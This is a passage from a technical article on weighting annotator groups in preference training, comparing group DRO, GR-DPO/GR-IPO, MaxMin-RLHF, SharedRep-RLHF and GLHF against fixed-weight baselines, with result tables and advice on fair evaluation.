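Quadrupling a group's weight has the same effect on the training objective as including each of its comparisons four times. The copies contain no new information about what the group wants, so they don't change which model fits the group best or make that estimate more certain.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF with small minorities. In their film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also valued brevity. In a mathematics task, both groups wanted correct answers, but the majority preferred brief solutions and the minority preferred detailed, step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score. The last row shows the result of max-min training with the true rewards instead of learned ones.

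| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep-RLHF | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

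The true-reward scores show that a shared model could have suited the groups' preferences much better. MaxMin-RLHF fell short mainly because it learned the rewards badly. The majority also did worse, scoring between 0.445 and 0.592 in the film-review task under MaxMin-RLHF, compared with 0.848 with true rewards. This is probably because much of the training targeted a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

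SharedRep-RLHF tries to add information from other groups. It learns a set of traits, such as brevity, from everyone's comparisons and treats each group's reward as a mixture of them. Under MaxMin-RLHF, the error bound for a group's reward shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N_g}$, where $N_g$ is the number of comparisons from that group. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a bound for SharedRep-RLHF that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the size of the whole dataset. The second bound is too optimistic for very small groups, because each group's mixture still has to be estimated from that group's comparisons, and one comparison is not enough.

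The benefit also varied. In the mathematics task, MaxMin-RLHF scored higher for the minority at minority shares of 15% and 20%. Its score was lower at 5% than at 1%, which suggests large differences between training runs. In a third task, on helpful and harmless dialogue, the majority was the worst-off group. With a minority share of 1%, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's score from −0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from −0.119 to −0.329, a worse result by the max-min standard.

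True rewards are available only in simulations. With real annotators, a developer can train on half of the group's comparisons and see how much the group's loss on new comparisons rises. A large rise suggests that collecting more comparisons would help. If the group is already at its loss floor, the loss will hardly change.

### When the model already fits the training data

Group DRO has little effect if the training loss is close to zero for every group. Sagawa and colleagues found this with large classifiers on three datasets: the bird photographs, celebrity portraits classified by hair colour, and pairs of sentences that might contradict each other. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

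| Dataset | Ordinary, trained to convergence | Group DRO, trained to convergence | Ordinary, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 60.0% | 76.9% | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| Portraits | 41.1% | 41.1% | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.7% | 66.4% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

The models trained to convergence classified at least 99% of the training examples correctly, even in the worst group. Reweighting had almost no effect on two of the datasets, though it added 17 points on the bird dataset. With early stopping, the models didn't fit every example, so the weights affected which ones they fitted. Ordinary training then performed poorly on the rare groups, while group DRO performed better on them and lowered average accuracy by at most 3 points. A strong penalty on large parameters also worked for the images, but not for the sentence pairs.

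Weights lose their influence because of the form of the logistic loss. Let $m$ be the margin by which the model favours the correct label. When $m$ is large, an example with weight $w$ contributes a gradient of about $w\,e^{-m}$, so multiplying the weight by ten has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln 10$, or 2.3. If the model can classify every training example correctly, the margins keep growing during training, and a fixed shift of 2.3 matters less and less. For a linear model, gradient descent eventually converges to the direction that maximizes the smallest margin, whatever the fixed positive weights are.

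The DPO loss is also logistic, with $m=\beta h$, so the argument applies whenever the model can order every comparison correctly. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and separate margins that start at zero. When the margin of the group with the larger weight reaches 3, the other group's is 0.93, and their losses are 0.05 and 0.33. After about a thousand times as many steps, the margins are 10 and 7.8, and both losses are below 0.001. The weights therefore matter a great deal until training has run for an extremely long time. Preference training is usually short, so language models may never reach that point.

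But a model can easily fit preference data perfectly. Ramesh and colleagues point out that datasets often contain only one labelled pair per prompt, which makes every preference look certain. DPO then keeps increasing the margin whatever the value of $\beta$, so a developer can't rely on a larger $\beta$ to prevent overfitting. IPO has a finite target margin, but if the model can reach it on every comparison, every group's loss is zero and the weights still have no influence.

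The argument fails when labels contradict each other, as in the eighty-against-twenty example. The weights then determine the compromise, no matter how long training lasts.

A group in this situation has a training loss near zero and a much higher loss on new comparisons. A group with too few comparisons can look the same, and the smallest group of bird photographs, with 56 examples, probably had both problems. To tell the two problems apart, a developer can stop training earlier and compare adaptive weights with equal weights. If adaptive weights now help the worst group on new comparisons, the near-perfect fit was hiding their effect. If they don't, the group probably needs more data.

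### Ranking groups by excess loss

The main reply to the loss-floor problem is to compare groups by excess loss. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta\max_g\,\big[L_g(\theta)-c_g\big],$$

where $c_g$ is the group's loss floor or another reference level. The program can keep its usual update and subtract $c_g$ from each measured loss. If the divided and united groups are both at their floors, their excess losses are zero and the weights stop moving.

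Excess loss also changes the compromise when two groups have to share an answer, for example when 60% of the divided group prefer A and 95% of the united group prefer B.

| Objective | Probability of "A beats B" | Divided group's loss | United group's loss | Divided group's excess | United group's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest worst-group loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Lowest worst-group excess loss | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

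Minimizing worst-group loss ignores the united group's much clearer preference. Minimizing excess loss instead moves the compromise toward that preference, but leaves the divided group with a higher loss than guessing would give.

The reference level is hard to estimate. Training a separate model for each group takes one run per group, and the estimates are least reliable for small groups. A model trained on only a few dozen comparisons can memorize them, which brings its training loss near zero and makes excess loss nearly equal to ordinary loss. The same model may do badly on new comparisons, so measuring its loss on those can set the reference too high.

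Multiplicative weights makes these errors worse because it adds them up at every step. In the earlier example with 25 comparisons, the standard error was 0.16. With a step size of 0.01 and no other changes, an error of that size would multiply the ratio of two groups' weights by 5 after 1,000 steps and by almost 9 million after 10,000. Under the softmax rule at a temperature of 0.1, the factor would stay at 5.

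Another option is to take the reference level from a single model trained on all the groups. The best-known method of this kind is DoReMi, published in 2023 for choosing the mixture of text used in pretraining. According to Ramesh and colleagues, a smaller model learns how much weight each topic should have, and a larger model then trains with those weights. Training one reference model takes less compute than training a model for every group, but the reference may itself perform poorly on a group. In the example of eighty against twenty, if the reference losses came from ordinary training, a new model with the same losses would have an excess loss of zero for both groups, and the minority would get no extra weight.

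### Minimax regret

Regret applies the same idea to reward. A group's regret is the difference between the value it would get from its own best model and the value it gets from the shared one. By the formula in Lemma 4, regret equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the group's best model to the shared model. This is the alignment gap in the MaxMin-RLHF theorem.

Minimax regret minimizes the largest regret of any group. This partly addresses Shirali and colleagues' objection to comparing rewards between groups, because a constant added to all of a group's rewards cancels out of its regret. But the result depends on which answers are available, since adding an answer that only one group likes raises that group's regret.

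The closest experiment in RLHF tests robustness to errors in the reward model rather than performance across groups. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considered all rewards within a set distance of the learned one. Standard robust training maximizes the model's lowest value under any of these rewards, while their method minimizes its largest regret. On a separate reward model not used in training, the peak score was 1.43 for their method, 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO and 0.79 for standard robust training.

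Standard robust training can be too cautious, as a case with two answers shows. Suppose the learned rewards are 1 and 0, and the errors in them can total up to 2. Standard robust training ignores the learned ranking and gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Minimizing regret gives the better-ranked answer a probability of 0.75, because always choosing the other answer would lead to large regret if the ranking is right.

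Wang and colleagues note that worst-case regret is usually much harder to optimize than worst-case value, because the best alternative changes with every possible reward. A fixed list of groups avoids most of this difficulty because each group has one best value, and once that is estimated, computing regret takes only a subtraction. The experiment therefore supports using regret for groups only by analogy, and the uncertain reference levels remain a problem.

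### Guarantees for every group

Brodkey and colleagues compare each group's result with its best possible result. They point out that GR-DPO controls only the largest group loss, so a group with a smaller loss can still be far from its own best. Their measure, distortion, is the group's average benefit from its best fixed mixture of answers divided by its average benefit from the learned model. A distortion of 1 means the model benefits the group as much as that mixture does.

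Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) is a method that handles overlapping groups, such as coffee experts and people with children. Training separately for every combination of $K$ groups could require $2^K$ models. GLHF instead learns one mixture of answers per group and gives a user who belongs to several groups a weighted blend of those groups' mixtures. It therefore requires each user's group memberships when it answers. After each comparison, it uses forms of multiplicative weights to adjust the mixtures and to raise the weight of those that did better than the blend.

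With enough data, every group's distortion is at most

$$\frac b2\cdot\frac{e^b+1}{e^b-1},$$

where $b$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The limit is 1.08 at $b=1$ and 2.07 at $b=4$. It rises with reliability because perfectly consistent choices show which answer a person prefers but not by how much. Brodkey and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this factor when group membership reveals nothing about preferences. If the members of a group share a favourite answer that the KL constraint permits, the group's distortion approaches 1.

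The first test of GLHF used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in six overlapping groups. The worst group's distortion averaged 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which learned one mixture for everyone. Choosing coffees at random gave 1.12, so Nash learning did worse for its worst group than random choice. The second test used simulated ratings of six answers to one question, and the averages were 1.07 for GLHF and 1.36 for Nash learning. Neither test used a trained language model or GR-DPO.

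A small group still needs enough data of its own. The error in the guarantee shrinks as $1/\sqrt{Tp}$, where $T$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the group's share of users. In the coffee test, for a group with a fifth of the respondents, the formula allows a fixed mixture to beat the learned policy by an average margin of about 2. No margin can exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out at that size, and the only evidence is the measured results.

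### How excess loss can excuse poor service

A group can have no excess loss or regret and still get poor answers. Suppose the original model is weak in a group's language, so that even the best available mixture gives its members a benefit of only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model that provides 0.2 has a distortion of 1 for that group. If a second group gets 0.82 out of a possible 0.90, its distortion is about 1.1, so a method that ranks groups by distortion would help the second group first.

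Careless labelling can have the same effect. It raises the group's measured loss floor, which makes the model's performance look close to the best possible. The reweighting then lowers the group's weight, when the group may need better data.

One response is to set minimum levels that don't depend on what each group could achieve. Brodkey and colleagues cite work by Latham and Moharrami, also from 2026, that maximizes the benefit to a target population while keeping protected groups above such minimums. The developer must then choose levels the model can reach. If the minimum is 0.6, two groups with strictly opposed preferences can't both reach it from one shared answer, and a multiplier enforcing it would keep rising, just as a group's weight does when its loss can't fall any further.

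## Adaptive weights compared with fixed weights

Adaptive weights are worth using only if they produce a better model than weights a developer sets once. The usual fixed choices are equal weights and each group's share of the data, as in pooled training. A developer can also run the adaptive method once, average its weights over the run, and train a new model with those averages as fixed weights. For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues proved that some fixed weights give the robust model, so the main advantage of the adaptive method in that case is that it finds them. With two groups, trying nine values between 0.1 and 0.9 would do nearly as well, but with five groups, steps of 0.1 give 1,001 combinations to try.

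### Simple balancing in classifiers

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared group DRO with two ways of balancing the data: balanced sampling, which draws from every group equally often, and subsampling, which discards examples until every group is the same size as the smallest. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and dataset, with five runs per combination. The table shows worst-group test accuracy on portraits, birds, sentence pairs and online comments.

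| Method | Portraits | Birds | Sentence pairs | Comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Balanced sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO's lead came entirely from the sentence-pair dataset. On the other three datasets, Group DRO averaged 81.3%, the same as balanced sampling, while subsampling averaged 82.2%. Subsampling also took 5 minutes per pass through its data instead of 39.

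Balancing does more harm on the sentence pairs. The groups depend on whether the second sentence contains a word such as "never". Such words make a contradiction more likely but appear in only 7% of pairs. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves about 4% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO can correct for such a mild pattern without giving up so much.

In these benchmarks the small groups are mostly also the hard ones, so weights based on size help the groups that need it. The groups' total weights don't have to be exactly equal. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for every example, and its best models were trained with unequal total weights across groups. The weights also varied widely within a single group, which a method that assigns one weight per group can't reproduce.

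### GR-DPO and GR-IPO

Ramesh and colleagues (2024) included a fixed-weight baseline in their synthetic tests, which had two groups, eight possible answers and 300 comparisons, and were each repeated with 20 random seeds. When the groups differed only in size, adaptive weights had a slightly lower worst-group loss than fixed weights that corrected for size, though in one version GR-IPO exactly matched the fixed weights. The advantage was larger when one group was also harder to learn because its members had to choose between more similar answers.

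Correcting for group size ignores how difficult each group is, so it is a weak baseline in the harder tests. Because these models are linear and their losses are convex, suitable fixed weights exist, and a sweep over a single parameter would have found weights close to them.

The synthetic data also avoid some of the problems that adaptive weights have in practice. The answer with the higher reward is always the preferred one, so no group has a high loss because of random labels. In the main tests, the two groups' reward formulas come out identical, so the groups agree about every answer. But the model receives their features in a different order, so one set of parameters can't fit both groups. The overfitting in GR-IPO described earlier occurred in one of the two versions where the groups disagreed. In that version, with unequal group sizes, GR-IPO had a higher reward error than both plain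 and size-corrected IPO.

On the survey data from five countries, the only baseline was plain IPO. The model was Gemma-2B, first trained to give each country's most popular answer. Each comparison paired that answer with a randomly chosen alternative. GR-IPO had higher worst-group accuracy than IPO and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups, as well as the lower worst-group loss mentioned earlier. It shifted weight to the second and fifth groups from the other three.

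If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, the two that gained weight are Egypt and Japan. Japan has 28% of the comparisons and Egypt 22%, so equal weights, the simplest fixed baseline, would have given both less weight than pooled training does and probably would not have helped them. Higher fixed weights for both groups would have been a better baseline. A developer could have chosen them from a single measurement, because the model ordered these groups' comparisons least accurately even before preference training. Without a run using such weights, the experiment shows that favouring the two groups helped, but not that the weights had to keep adapting.

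The runs also differed in their learning rates and schedules. GR-IPO's learning rate was twice that of IPO, although the paper describes each as the best for its method. In the program, the timing of learning-rate cuts depended on worst-group loss for GR-IPO but on average loss for IPO, so some of the gain may have come from a schedule that suited the worst group. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) expect GR-IPO to have no significant advantage over standard training when groups are similar in size and difficulty.

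### MaxMin-RLHF and an even mix

Chakraborty and colleagues tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2 with the film reviews described earlier. Training on the lowest reward produced reviews that were both positive and short. The baselines didn't include a fixed, equally weighted sum of the rewards for sentiment and brevity. Such a sum might also have worked, since a review can easily be both short and positive.

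The larger experiment, on Tulu2-7B, is closer to a fair test. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with 30 training users in each group, and also judged the results. The baselines were single reward models trained on mixes from 1:1 to 10:1. The 1:1 mix is the closest to equal fixed weights. The table gives win rates against the original model for the worse-off group in each pair, then the average of both groups.

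| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 | Single reward, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.5%, 58.8% | 52.0%, 54.0% | 45.1%, 50.1% |
| Second | 54.5%, 55.3% | 53.7%, 53.9% | 46.0%, 50.0% |
| Third | 55.6%, 56.7% | 52.6%, 54.2% | 45.0%, 50.5% |

Moving from a 10:1 mix to an even one raised the worse-off group's win rate by 7.4 points on average. MaxMin-RLHF added another 3.1 points and also raised the average of both groups. Each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so the extra 3.1 points could be due to chance.

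Even if the gain is real, it may not come from adaptive weights. MaxMin-RLHF learned a separate reward model for each group, while the baselines used a single model for both. MaxMin-RLHF did not include a baseline trained on the average of the two learned rewards. *APPA* later made that comparison in the survey tests described earlier. On Gemma-2-2B, its adaptive rule consistently did better for the worst group than training on the average reward did. Training on the lowest reward alone, as MaxMin-RLHF does, beat the average less consistently.

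The quality of the reward models also limits how much the weights can help. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities, the minority's scores came near the majority's only when the minority made up about 20% of the data.

### Newer preference studies with fixed baselines

*AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels et al., 2025) compares adaptive DPO with both common fixed choices, pooled data and equal sampling from every task, on helpfulness, harmlessness and coding. The adaptive method first trains a specialist model on each task, then gives more weight to the tasks where the shared model's loss is furthest above the specialist's. It did better than the baselines in every experiment, and its average performance was up to 9.42% higher than with "uniform data mixing". It is unclear which baseline this figure refers to, because the paper uses "uniform" both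 for counting every comparison equally and for sampling every task equally.

Corrado and colleagues' method also differs from the baselines in more than its adaptive weights, because it counts only the part of each example's loss that exceeds the specialist's loss on that example. Once the shared model matches the specialist on an example, that example no longer affects training, which could prevent overfitting under any weights. A run with the same cut-off and equal fixed weights would separate the effect of the cut-off from that of the adaptive weights. The specialists together also see as much data as one pass of pooled training, so the same computing budget would allow a second fixed-weight run.

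*TPO* tests the effect of group reweighting separately by switching on one part of its method at a time. Across two small models and five test conditions, reweighting alone changed worst-group accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.3 points compared with plain DPO, with an average change of +0.35 points. For the smaller model, training on slightly altered representations of the prompts raised worst-group accuracy by 3 to 6 points without group reweighting. The six groups were clusters that an algorithm found in the text rather than groups of people with known differences, so there may have been little for the weights to correct.

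On reasoning tasks, the method from Ramesh and colleagues (2026) beat equally weighted GRPO by a much wider margin on the worst task, but it combines adaptive weights with a new sampler.

### Mixing average and worst-group loss

The trade-off parameter $\chi$ in GR-DPO combines fixed and adaptive weights in one objective:

$$(1-\chi)\sum_g\mu_gL_g(\theta)+\chi\max_gL_g(\theta).$$

At $\chi=0$ this is ordinary training with fixed weights $\mu_g$, and at $\chi=1$ it is group DRO. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) leave the tuning of $\chi$ to future work, but the 80/20 example shows how a larger $\chi$ takes weight from the majority when the minority is worst off. If the fixed weights equal the groups' shares of the data, the minority's total weight is $0.2+0.8\chi$ while it remains the worst-off group.

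| $\chi$ | Minority's total weight | Minority's loss | Average loss over all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.125 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0.375 or more | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first increases in $\chi$ help the minority while barely raising the average loss. Raising $\chi$ from 0 to 0.125 lowers the minority's loss by 0.41 and raises the average loss by only 0.03, because the average loss is almost flat near its minimum. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.375 lowers the minority's loss by 0.22 and raises the average loss by 0.10.

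When $\chi$ is below 0.375, the adaptive part settles with all its weight on the minority. At $\chi=0.25$, fixed weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would therefore give the same model. Above 0.375, the best model stays the same, and raising $\chi$ only widens the range over which the weights can swing. In the earlier example with curved losses, simultaneous updates and equal fixed weights, the swings die out if the weight step size is below $1/(2\chi)$, so halving $\chi$ doubles the largest stable step.

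*TPO* instead caps how much of the total weight can move away from the groups' shares of the data. With five equal groups and a cap of 0.2, one group can still lose all its weight, whereas $\chi=0.2$ leaves every group with at least 0.16.

### How reported results can hide instability

The rule for choosing a checkpoint can matter more than the training method. Idrissi and colleagues chose every model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group test accuracy fell by 14.9 points for group DRO, 17.2 for balanced sampling and 10.4 for subsampling. The largest difference between these three methods was 2.1 points, so a comparison of methods means little unless it uses the same rule to choose every checkpoint.

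Choosing the best checkpoint can also make an oscillating run look stable. In the steady cycle described earlier, the best checkpoint is almost perfect, with a worst-group loss close to 1, but stopping at a random step would give a loss of about 1.5 on average.

The best checkpoint's measured accuracy is partly luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured accuracy has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest measurement will be 4.6 points too high on average. Choosing the checkpoint on validation data and reporting its accuracy on separate test data removes this bias.

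Error bars don't always show how much training runs vary. In Mukherjee and colleagues' mathematics test, MaxMin-RLHF's scores for the minority rose and fell erratically as the minority's share of the data grew, yet the reported errors were at most 0.004. These errors probably describe variation within the evaluation rather than between training runs. Repeating the training also doesn't remove the noise from a small test set. In the five-country survey, the test set held about 57 comparisons for Egypt, so an accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of 6 percentage points.

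Plots of weights averaged across runs can also hide oscillation. If five runs swing at different times, their average swings less than half as much as a typical run. Tuning also favours the adaptive method. *STaR-DRO* notes that a very small weight step size leaves the weights nearly equal. A search over step sizes therefore nearly includes the equal-weight baseline, and the setting it selects does at least as well on the validation data.

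A fair comparison would give both methods the same number of tuning runs and log the following:

- The weight, training loss and held-out loss of every group throughout each run, with a separate plot for each seed. Corrado and colleagues plot weights beside excess losses for one of their experiments.
- The share of useful examples that each group supplied, since a group can have a high weight and still contribute little to the updates.
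- Results for the final model and for the chosen checkpoint, with the selection rule and the number of checkpoints considered.
- The average and worst-group results of every seed, and the number of test examples in each group.
- Results for pooled data, for equal weights, and for the adaptive run's average weights held constant.

To test whether the feedback itself matters, the developer can record the weights from an adaptive run and replay them, step by step, while training one more model with a different seed. The new model gets the same schedule, but its own losses can't change the weights. If it performs as well as the adaptive run and better than the run with constant average weights, the timing of the weight changes mattered but the feedback during training did not.
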